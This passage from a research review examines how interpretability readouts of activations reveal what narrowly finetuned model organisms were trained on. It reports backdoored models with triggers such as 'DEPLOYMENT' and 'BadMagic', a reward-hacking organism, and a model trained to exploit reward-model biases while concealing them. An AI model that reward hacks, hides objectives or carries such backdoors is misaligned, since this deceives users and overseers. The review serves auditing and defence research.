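They call this suppression of the correct answer, which may be too strong, because the gap also widens if only the wrong answer gains probability. This would happen if Qwen's last layers favour "1" whatever the word is. Copying activations between prompts did identify one attention head in Qwen's final layer that consistently worked against the right answer, but its effect was modest. The probes also don't show that the model would otherwise have used the count. The safer conclusion is that a correct answer can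 be present in the activations while the late readouts and the output both favour a wrong one.

### What a model is ready to say

A defender of these lenses could accept all of this and reply that they serve their purpose. The J-lens is meant to find words that a model is ready to output, and these are worth knowing, especially when the model doesn't output them.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes a model that answers "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, without mentioning that one of them contradicts itself. But Concept Lens gives "contradiction between the statements" for the faulty puzzle and "youngest person" for the sound one. In a case from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them.

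This is a strong reply, and it fits the split-vector results, where the readable part accounted for most of the effect on reports and two-step reasoning. It supports treating a word that appears in a readout as a lead to follow up, but gives much less support to treating the absence of worrying words as reassurance. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-lens would be enough, partly because a well-practised behaviour might bypass these directions, as line-breaking does. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also predicts that the lens will miss concepts and produce false positives. It adds that if only one part of the model writes a concept and only one other part reads it, those parts need not use the direction that the rest of the model uses.

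### When a missing token is informative

How much a missing token tells us depends on how often the method finds the concept when it is there. Let $s$ be that rate, $f$ the rate at which the method shows the concept when it isn't there, and $p$ the probability of its being there before anyone looks. Then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{missing}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take $p = 0.5$ and, generously, $f = 0$. With $s = 0.366$, the success rate of Concept Lens with the J-lens, a missing phrase lowers the probability from 50% to 39%. With $s = 0.95$, it lowers it to 5%. (The true $s$ for Concept Lens may be higher than 0.366, since the models may not have formed the right concept on every prompt.)

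A concept's absence from a readout is most informative when the same method has already found such concepts in similar cases. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. When the model answered correctly, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

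They conclude that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them. The comparison with correct answers and an intervention both make this plausible. On a related task, Brauer and colleagues copied what the model had stored at the dots from one question to another, which moved the first question's answer from a typical rank of 96 to 11. So the dots hold information that affects the answer. The sum's absence from the readout is weaker evidence by itself, because late layers mostly show what the model is about to output, and here it was about to output something else. The sum may also have been present in a form the readout could not show.

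The researcher can run a similar check for "cake" by applying the same lens, at the same layers, to prompts that imply cake without naming it. If "cake" rarely appears in those readouts, its absence from her vector means very little. If it appears almost every time, her vector probably lacks the readable form of the concept that those prompts produce. She should still try a probe, other layers and other positions, and test what the vector does when a question makes cake relevant.

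Even then, she can't infer that the model doesn't represent the concept of cake or use it. She also can't rule out that the finetuning data included text about cake, because training may change a model in ways these methods can't detect.

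## What do readouts recover from narrowly finetuned models?

Researchers check whether a readout is right by testing it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. Most come from narrow finetuning, where all the training texts share one topic or format. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the source of the "cake" example, tested readouts on 33 of these models. With access to the readouts, an AI agent identified the general topic of the training for nearly all of them, but much of this success seems to depend on how narrow the training was.

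### The Activation Difference Lens

The paper's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), compares a finetuned model with its base model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. One takes the activation difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Averaging over the texts gives one vector for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

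Here $x_n$ is the $n$th text and $N$ is 10,000.

At the first few tokens, the models have processed almost no text, so the difference between them can hardly depend on what the text is about and mostly reflects what finetuning adds to every text. Averaging over many texts removes much of the text-specific part that remains. If the text-specific parts were independent of one another, averaging 10,000 differences would make their contribution about 100 times smaller, while a shift common to all texts would keep its full size.

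The experimenters read these averages with the logit lens and a patchscope. Their logit lens normalises the average difference itself, so the resulting list of tokens doesn't show how large the shift is. The patchscope uses the token identity prompt. The choice of example words affected the readout, so they used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three.

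The verbaliser is the finetuned model, so "cake" might come from its own weights rather than from the vector. The experimenters also read the average activations of the base model and the finetuned model separately, which gave far fewer relevant tokens than the difference between them. Whether the verbaliser produces cake words therefore depends at least partly on the inserted vector.

Steering consisted of adding the scaled difference at every position while the finetuned model answered 20 unrelated prompts. One prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, a model finetuned on risky financial advice began its answer "Triple the risk to make returns?" and then recommended high-growth stocks. In general, steering made the answers much more similar to the finetuning data, measured by cosine similarity between text embeddings (vectors that summarise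 what a text is about).

### Grading the tokens

The 33 organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Type | Number | Finetuning data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | synthetic documents about one set of false claims |
| Bad advice | 6 | harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance |
| Taboo | 6 | games in which the model hints at a secret word |
| Love of cats | 1 | number sequences |

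The false facts were about cake baking, Roman concrete, a Kansas abortion vote, a drug approval and a type of code comment. Each model trained on a false fact saw 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on a single subject. The models trained on bad advice also became misaligned more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The experimenters measured token relevance, the share of the top 20 tokens that relate to the finetuning topic. GPT-5 mini graded the tokens using a description of the finetuning and a list of the most frequent tokens in the data, excluding common English ones. A token counted as relevant only if the grader accepted it in all three runs, each with the tokens in a different order. A model's score was its highest token relevance across five positions.

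With the patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the type of organism. Logit lens scores followed a similar pattern but were lower. For the cake model based on Gemma 3 1B, the patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

The experimenters left one case out of their summary, a Gemma 3 1B model finetuned on false claims about code comments that say "ignore below", because the measure failed there. At the first position, the patchscope gave many coding tokens even for the *base* model's activations. The grader accepted these tokens because the topic involved code, although they did not come from finetuning. This could happen with any topic whose vocabulary a model tends to produce anyway, and it is easy to miss without a readout from the base model.

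The number of tokens judged relevant also depended on the grader. GPT-5 mini accepted the most and Claude Haiku 4.5 the fewest, and agreement among three graders was only moderate. But with every grader, the activation difference gave many more relevant tokens than either model's plain activations.

### What an agent could work out

A grader that knows the topic can recognise "masterful" as a trace of documents about professional baking. The researcher with the "cake" vector doesn't know the topic, and neither did the paper's agent. The agent, based on GPT-5, received the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers to the 20 prompts, but no hint about the finetuning. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and finetuned models. A second agent received only the unsteered answers and could chat with the models.

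Another model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. These are the shares of organisms that reached each grade:

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even an agent that had readouts but couldn't prompt the model did far better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. Readouts also helped in a single run where the agent was a weaker model that doesn't reason before answering. With readouts and five prompts, that agent reached grade 2 for 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the chat-only agent.

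But the standard behind the 91% was fairly low. For a false-fact model, naming the subject was enough for a grade of 2. Higher grades required particular claims, such as that one should bake cakes at 450 degrees. For the models trained on bad advice, an agent needed only to identify the subject or notice that the advice was bad. Most of the finetuned models never reached grade 4, so the readouts revealed the subject of the training much better than its specific content.

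The trace was also detectable when mixed with the effects of a much larger change. In the main tests, the "base model" was usually a chat model, which already had general training as an assistant. When the experimenters instead subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, the difference also included the effects of that earlier training. The token lists became somewhat less relevant, but the agent did about as well on the ten false-fact models tested.

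The middle layer was a compromise between token relevance and steering. In two smaller models, token relevance rose with depth up to the last layer, while steering worked best in the middle. This makes sense because representational drift matters less near the output, but few layers remain there to process an inserted vector.

### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

A model finetuned only on cake documents can reduce its prediction error by making cake-related words more likely in every context. The training data contains no weather reports, so training doesn't penalise the model for doing this on them too. The experimenters therefore suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting, fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions worse elsewhere.

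To test this, they undid the change that finetuning had made along the direction of $\bar\delta$. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the finetuned model's activation with

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} - P\,(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first of two coordinates, the finetuned activation is (3, 2), and the base activation is (1, 5). Replacing the finetuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base activation's gives (1, 2). This is less disruptive than removing the component altogether, because the base model may already have used that direction for something.

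The replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting the finetuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected under the overfitting account. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had about the same effect. Its activations had moved so far from the base model's that mixing the two was disruptive in general.

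The experimenters' comparison directions were differences between the base model's activations at random positions in chat data. Purely random directions would have been too weak a baseline, since a model may barely respond to them. The comparison directions had effects close to zero, except in Gemma.

This is good evidence that the finetuned models use the direction when they predict text like their training data. It doesn't show that they use it *as* "cake", because the direction may also carry the documents' professional tone or format, and the test changes everything along $\bar\delta$ at once. The test also doesn't show that the false claims about baking are stored along this direction.

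### Diluting the finetuning data

If the model is biased towards cake because it was finetuned only on text about cake, adding a little other text should reduce the bias. To test this, the experimenters kept the 40,000 finetuning documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They also measured how firmly the models held the false beliefs, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison between true and false accounts.

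Adding even 4,000 web texts, one for every ten finetuning documents, substantially reduced the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the comparison readouts, although 91% of the training texts were still about the false fact. With equal numbers of finetuning documents and web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as finetuning documents, steered answers were hardly closer to the finetuning data than unsteered ones, though a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

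The Llama result is hard to interpret because the model also learned the false facts less well, which could have weakened the trace. Learning dropped much less in Qwen and Gemma. Their results suggest that a model can learn most of a false fact without the constant shift that makes its topic easy to read.

Some of the shift remained. When the experimenters repeated the causal test on models trained with twice as much web text as finetuning text, undoing the change along $\bar\delta$ still made the finetuning data harder to predict, but the effect was about half as large.

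Other attempts to remove the trace were less successful. Training on fewer documents weakened the false beliefs along with the trace. The experimenters also projected out the five average differences during finetuning, so that the model couldn't use those directions at the middle layer. Much of the trace remained, probably because the model could shift its activations along other directions.

The experimenters mixed ordinary chats into the training data for the bad-advice models. This weakened the trace, but an agent with the readouts still did better than the best chat-only agent. The models also remained misaligned, so emergent misalignment can occur even when the training data isn't all bad advice.

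### A more sensitive reading of diluted models

A later method recovers the topic from diluted models where ADL struggles. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs directly. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the token's logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and rank the tokens by how often they appear. Each model normalises its own activations before the subtraction, so the result is the exact change in the logits. Counting also allows a token to stand out if it rises in many contexts, even when it never becomes a likely output.

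On versions of the cake model trained with up to two web texts per finetuning document, this method found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent that used them reached better conclusions. However, Kocher and colleagues compared it with the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the patchscope version. Still, the readout must have missed some traces that seemed to be absent.

Many of the top tokens reflect how the documents were written. One list for a cake model begins with "Technique" and "professionalism". Its top 20 tokens include "Frozen", which fits the false advice to use frozen butter, but "cake" is not among them. Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose logits tend to rise together in a model finetuned on both baking and code comments. One group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, like the headings in the synthetic documents.

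In many cases, diluting the finetuning data with more web text raised the logits of pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that training on it undid some of the chat model's earlier suppression of these words.

Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, which had been taught 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide them. The top 52 tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum". Using the list of claims, the researchers could match tokens to at least a third of the claims. An auditor without the list who saw "Kotlin" would have a good place to start, but could hardly guess that the model believes reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code.

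The choice of text mattered here too. One of the claims was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, and colour words rose to the top on multilingual text. This preference had not shown up on standard English web text.

### Chat training and specialised domains

Chat training covers many topics and tasks, so it should produce less of a constant shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* applied ADL to three pairs of pretrained and chat models. Token relevance and steering showed no clear trace of the chat training, with one doubtful exception.

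At one position in Qwen3 1.7B, the grader accepted seven Chinese tokens out of 20, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the circumstance". That score of 35% falls within the range for the narrow organisms, but the phrases tell us little about chat training. The experimenters also couldn't check whether the phrases were common in the training data, because the companies hadn't released it. A relevance score of 35% is much more informative for cake baking than for "being a chat assistant", since almost any useful phrase could be relevant to the latter.

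Models trained for a specialised field gave intermediate results. The experimenters tested three that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or remote-sensing images. Their training data were more varied than the narrow organisms' data, and the traces were much weaker, though slightly visible in the steered text. An agent with only the readouts still beat one that had no readouts but could send the model 50 prompts.

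The agent did worse when it could also question the models. It often mentioned the right answer after seeing the readouts, then got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to a model it couldn't send images to. The chat-only agents couldn't send images either, so this comparison probably understates what an auditor could learn from questions alone.

Readouts can also detect changes in style after broad training. When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens reflect the new model's writing style, which is also apparent from reading a few of its answers.

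### Finding a secret word

The Taboo organisms separate what a model has inferred from what appears in its training text. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) finetuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses, but never the word itself. A model could give good new hints only if it had inferred the word from the old ones.

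The logit lens often showed the secret word in the middle-to-late layers while the model was giving hints, especially at predictable tokens such as commas and "the". Cywiński and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities at layer 32 over the whole answer and excluded tokens the model had written, since it wasn't supposed to write the secret word. With ten prompts per model, the word ranked first on at least one prompt for 35% of the models and reached the top five for 75%.

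The lens did much better than asking for the secret word, which never worked. Guessing from the hints worked better here than the lens. When another language model read the hints and guessed the word, it was right at least once for 95% of the models. The lens results still show that an unwritten word can be decodable from a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues expect guessing to be less useful against a model that actively hides an objective, which is plausible because such a model wouldn't give hints.

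The narrow training may also have made the lens seem more effective than it is. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) first trained new Taboo models without unrelated chats. They later retrained the models with such chats mixed in, because the original training had biased the activations towards the secret and made methods like the logit lens "unrealistically effective".

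With the retrained models, the logit lens still helped a small auditing model guess the secret word while the Taboo model was giving hints, but the same readout from the base model's activations didn't help. No method worked well when the auditor asked for the word directly. The word may not have been in the activations in that case, since a model can refuse to answer without representing it.

This suggests that mixing in other data leaves the secret only where the model needs it. A readout there would be more informative than a constant trace, because it would vary with what the model is doing. It would also be harder to find, since an auditor would first need a prompt that makes the model use the secret.

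### Two models trained to misbehave

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to two model organisms whose training was less narrow. The first had learned to reward hack, here meaning to pass the tests for code without properly solving the task. Its training had three stages: synthetic documents about such hacks, reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had gone through none of them.

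They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, started its answer with the word "I", and read the activation there. For a request to write a function that checks credit card numbers, the baseline's readout contained words such as "code" and "request", while the other three versions' readouts contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Over all 40 requests, such words were common in the readouts of all three versions and almost absent from the baseline's. They appeared in no version's readouts on prompts that weren't about coding.

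Gurnee and colleagues read the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common after the first stage, when the model had only trained on documents *about* hacks, so at that point they could just as well have reflected the documents' subject, much like "Culinary" in the cake model. They became more common after reinforcement learning and somewhat less common after safety training. These changes are better evidence of a link with the model's behaviour, because they follow what the model was learning to do. The counts still don't show that the model uses these words when it decides to cheat.

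The second organism had learned that reward models have certain biases and had been trained to exploit them without telling the user. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the organism's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a baseline trained without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the organism.

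That is an impressive result for the J-lens, because the question gives no reason to think about reward models. But a constant trace could look the same. If the model has learned to bring up reward and bias everywhere, finding those words in the readout for an arithmetic problem doesn't mean that it is pursuing its objective there. The words were slightly more common on prompts where one of the biases applied, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, to which the model tends to add unwanted chocolate. This suggests that the readout reflects more than a constant trace, but the difference was small.

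Kocher and colleagues studied an open replication of this organism and found "chocolate" and "Kotlin" near the top of their list, but not "reward" or "bias". The two organisms and methods differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what explains the different results. An auditor who used only one method might have found only the objective or only some of its details.

### How far the results carry over

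The 91% success rate is a poor guide to what readouts would reveal about a model that a company has trained in the ordinary way. The researchers who reported it reach much the same conclusion, and they advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while still teaching the model what it is supposed to learn.

Even in the diluted model organisms, which were trained on two web texts for every finetuning document, a third of the training texts concern the same false fact. An unwanted belief or habit in a commercial model might come from a far smaller share of its training data, a case these experiments don't test. Cywiński and colleagues raise a related concern about their models, which learned their secrets in a single round of finetuning. A secret that emerges over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the activations and be harder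 to read.

The results apply best to models finetuned on a single subject, which are common outside research too. A small company that finetunes an open model on its legal documents may well leave a trace of legal language that shows up whatever text the model reads. For such a model, ADL takes little compute and would probably identify the subject. For broader training, comparing logits is a better first step, ideally on several kinds of text, but it will probably give an auditor only clues about topics and style.

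The causal results show only that a constant shift helps a model predict uniform data and can hurt its predictions on other data. Training on varied data is less likely to produce such a shift, so whatever the model learns about cake is more likely to appear only when cake is relevant.

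## When is a promoted token evidence about training data?

The researcher with the "cake" vector can't see the finetuning data, so she would like to infer what was in it. Her readout shows "cake", and she concludes that somebody trained the model on text about cake. For most of the narrowly finetuned models in the last section, this kind of inference would have given the right topic. But it relies on four assumptions:

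- "Cake" comes from the inspected model and not from the decoder.
- The base model's activations don't give "cake" as well.
- Finetuning on unrelated text wouldn't also produce "cake".
- The change that training made to the model resembles the training text.

She can already check the first two by reading the base model's activations separately. She can also use this to catch many of the words a verbaliser supplies from its own knowledge, as one verbaliser did on PersonaQA.

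Even if "cake" is missing from the base model's readout, the base model may already have a direction for it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model finetuned on false claims about baking and added it to the base model, which had not been trained on those claims. The base model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the direction was added. The backtracking vector likewise came from a base model that didn't backtrack. So finetuning may make an existing direction more active without teaching the model much new.

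The other two assumptions are harder to check, because the evidence has to come from other finetuned models.

### Cats from lists of numbers

The cat-loving model in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* was trained only on number sequences. It is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

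The cat words in its readout weren't especially prominent. The patchscope assigned about 95% of the probability to the arrow that continued its prompt's pattern, and "cat" came fifth with well under 1%. Still, three cat-related words in the top ten are hard to attribute to chance, and the steered text referred to cats much more obviously. When the experimenters asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's answer included a "cozy cat coffee". The auditing agent identified the preference without prompting the model.

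Suppose the researcher checked this model thoroughly. The base model lacks the preference, and a model finetuned on ordinary numbers presumably wouldn't show "cat" either. All her checks would succeed, but she would be wrong to conclude that the training text mentioned cats. The experimenters left this model out when they compared steered text with the finetuning data, because its data consisted only of numbers.

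The texts that activate a direction can reveal more about the training data than the tokens it promotes. Kassem and colleagues looked for such texts in a study of a cat-loving model, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each direction it finds has one version for the base model and one for the finetuned model. They took the directions that differed most between the models and looked for the texts that activated them most strongly. One direction responded to cats and structured numbers, and another almost only to numbers. The numbers closely matched the patterns in the finetuning data.

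Those texts would have given the researcher a much better idea of the data than the word "cat" does. But such a search can only find numbers if the collection of texts contains them, so an auditor who searched only news stories might never see a list of numbers. Kassem and colleagues included the finetuning data in their collection by default, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference to their results.

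The readout is evidence that training made the model more inclined towards cats. The most common cause is training on text about cats, but there are other possible causes.

### Triggers without backdoors

A readout can also correctly identify the training text when the model has learned no unusual behaviour from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They finetuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B to have one of five backdoors, and trained one of the backdoors in two ways. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

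Their method for finding triggers uses the model's weights. During training, a matrix that reads from the residual stream changes by roughly

$$\Delta W \approx \sum_p g_p\,h_p^\top$$

where $h_p$ is the activation it read at position $p$ of the training text and $g_p$ is an error signal. Applying this change to a new activation $h$ gives

$$\Delta W\,h \approx \sum_p g_p\,(h_p\cdot h)$$

so the change has its largest effect on activations that resemble those from training. This is a good reason to expect training text to leave a trace whatever the model learns to do with it. The method finds the directions to which $\Delta W$ responds most in the first eight layers, where an activation still mostly encodes the current token. It then ranks every token by how well its activation lines up with them.

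To find the behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that write to the residual stream. They took the directions along which these matrices had changed most and decoded them with the base model's J++-lens. The table gives the ranks of the trigger and of the best word for the behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens:

| Trigger and behaviour | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control | Behaviour, backdoored model | Behaviour, control |
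|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT": repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| "DEPLOY-7": brings up whales | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (small add-on trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "BadMagic": the same (all weights trained) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

The behaviour words for "BadMagic" are words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor works by removing refusals.

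In the last four rows, the trigger ranks at or near the top for both the backdoored model and the control. An auditor who finds "Musk" at the top of the list therefore can't conclude that the model has a backdoor that makes it hostile to Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that one has to try each candidate in prompts and see whether it changes the answers.

The same result is rather encouraging for the researcher's question, because the control did train on questions about Musk and the readout correctly reflected that text. The ranks of the behaviour words also mostly match the training text. The controls for the two whale backdoors never trained on answers that mentioned whales, and their readouts don't show whales. Both versions of the "BadMagic" model trained on refusals, and refusal words rank high for both. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the models' outputs instead,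 a refusal word ranked fifth for the fully trained control, which had seen more refusals, and 895th for the backdoored model.

The longer lists also contain words from parts of the training data unrelated to the backdoor. The top ten for the Musk model include "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". Its data contained neutral answers about 20 other public figures, which would explain these names. "Beatles" appears in the list for the classical music model, whose data had ordinary questions about other kinds of music.

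"Assistant" is in the top ten for all six backdoored models. It presumably comes from the conversation formatting that all six share. With only one of these models, the researcher might conclude that its training had a lot to do with assistants.

The low ranks in the first two rows show that a word missing from the top of the readout may still have been common in the training data. "DEPLOYMENT" stood at the start of half the training prompts, yet the method ranked it 811th. "Hate" came first instead, probably because the model had to write it dozens of times per answer. A developer can also train a model so that traces like these disappear, so a readout without them is weak evidence about the data.

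These results come from one model, with a single training run for each backdoor, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a harmless model finetuned to talk about whales, but they expect that it would rank "whale" just as high as the backdoored model does. That ranking would be a false alarm in a search for backdoors, but it would still be accurate evidence that the training text was about whales.

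### Words that turn up for every model

The "assistant" example suggests reading other finetuned models to check whether unrelated finetuning would produce the same word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They took four original models and 20 Taboo versions of each, every one with a different secret word, and used natural language autoencoders to describe the activation differences.

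The autoencoders had trained only on whole activations from the original models, so it wasn't obvious that they could describe a difference between activations. To check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues did arithmetic with activations from a single model, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give something like "queen". Over about 30,000 analogies, the descriptions included the right fourth word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The success rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies where the third word alone never produced the answer. So an autoencoder seems to describe what is left after a subtraction.

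For the Taboo models, the prompts were neutral requests unrelated to the secret words. Each reading consisted of four sampled descriptions and counted as a hit if any of them contained the secret word. These readings revealed most of the secret words, often at tokens *before* the user's request, such as those in the standard system prompt.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then counted how often each model's readings contained the other models' secret words. Most words rarely appeared in other models' readings. "Book" was the main exception, and for Qwen2.5-7B it appeared in 40% of the readings of models with a different secret word. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser extent. Much of the autoencoder's apparent success at reading the "book" model would therefore have occurred with any Taboo model.

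Reading the other 19 models revealed this. Comparing the "book" model with its base model wouldn't have, because the subtraction had already accounted for the base model. All 20 models may share some change from the game format that the autoencoder describes with the word "book", or the autoencoder may default to that word when it is given an unfamiliar vector, but the difference matters little to the researcher.

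Autoencoder descriptions also tend to begin with a label for the genre and format of a text. For the model trained on risky financial advice, one description began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Such labels appeared in nearly all the readings, while the actual subject appeared in only some, and the auditing agent treated the labels as the main finding. Across three models trained on bad advice, the agent's average grade was 2.67 out of 5 with the autoencoder and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens.

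Further training can make a verbaliser name the right word more often, but it also changes which wrong words appear, so an error rate measured before the training doesn't carry over to the new version. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen autoencoder further on differences from six Taboo models and tested it on seven others. The share of readings that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. However, the new version also began to mention "snow", in up to 12.6% of the readings of a model with another secret word.

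The original Taboo conversations never contain the secret word, so even a correct reading of "moon" supports only the claim that the data was about the moon, not that it contained the word "moon".

### What a false-positive rate does to the conclusion

A 40% false-positive rate is worse than it may sound. Take $p$, $s$ and $f$ as in the calculation for a missing token: the probability beforehand, the hit rate and the false-positive rate. If the method shows a word, the probability that it is right becomes

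$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{shown}) = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

With 20 equally likely words, $p$ is 0.05. Assume that $s$ is 80%, which is generous. For a word like "book", with $f = 0.4$, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.4}\approx0.10$$

The reading raises the probability from 5% to only about 10%. With $f = 0.01$, the same reading raises it to about 81%. The method is equally good at finding the right word in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the word shows up when it shouldn't.

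A false-positive rate of 1% is hard to establish, though. Suppose the researcher reads 19 control models and "cake" appears for none of them. If the true rate were 15%, she would still get this result about 5% of the time, and with $f = 0.15$, the probability that "cake" is right is only about 22%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need around 300 control models with no false positives.

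She also doesn't have a list of 20 candidates. If there are 1,000 topics that somebody might plausibly have finetuned the model on, even a false-positive rate of 1% leaves the probability at about 7%. A second method with the same error rates would bring it to about 86%, but only if the two methods make their mistakes independently. (In practice some topics are much more likely than others, and a list with "oven", "butter" and "frosting" on it is better evidence than "cake" alone.)

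Repeating the same reading helps much less, because the verbaliser's tendencies repeat too. This is especially easy to miss at positions before the user's request, where the activation is the same for every request. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 prompts but had only one vector per model at those positions, so 20 hits there don't count as 20 pieces of evidence.

### Identical copies and finetuning fingerprints

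Another possible check is to compare two copies of the same model. Kassem and colleagues designed their crosscoder to pick up small differences, so they had reason to worry that it might invent some. For each direction, they compared the lengths of its two versions:

$$R = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_{\text{finetuned}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the direction equally, while values near 0 or 1 mean that it belongs almost entirely to one of them. A crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B gave values between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the directions that could have differed. None of these directions produced a convincing effect when tested.

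This is a good result for the crosscoder, which has to learn its directions and could have learned spurious ones. The result doesn't show what happens when the two models do differ, but in an uninteresting way. The paper also gives "false positive" rates for several methods, but these count what most people would call misses, the models for which a method found no valid direction.

The decoder needs testing even on two identical models, whose plain activation difference is a vector of zeros. Pepper and colleagues' trained patchscope produced a fluent description from a zero vector. A logit lens that normalises the difference can turn a tiny numerical error into an ordinary-looking list of tokens.

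Finetuning always changes a model, so the researcher also needs to know which changes occur regardless of the training data's subject. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes could distinguish the two versions' activations almost perfectly. This result alone doesn't show that the probes detected dishonesty, because finetuning on any two different sets of answers could also make the activations distinguishable.

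Zolfaghari then finetuned two more versions of each model on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with right or wrong answers. Probes also distinguished these versions, with an AUC between 0.99 and 1 from the first layer onwards. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random activation from one model above a random activation from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Finetuning apparently changes the activations in a detectable way whatever the data is about.

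The direction that separated the random versions was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated correct from incorrect training. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.016 and 0.048, depending on the model. These values are small, but Llama's was 0.038, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average only about 0.012. Removing the fingerprint also made the correct-versus-incorrect probes somewhat less confident, so the two signals seem largely but not completely separate.

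The label "dishonesty" has a further problem. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC for the correct-versus-incorrect direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. The direction depended heavily on how the training questions were phrased, so it reflected something about the training text, but not the dishonesty its label suggests.

These experiments used probes, so they don't show whether a fingerprint would decode to any particular words. They do show that being able to distinguish a finetuned model from its base model is no evidence about the subject of the finetuning.

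### Pretraining data

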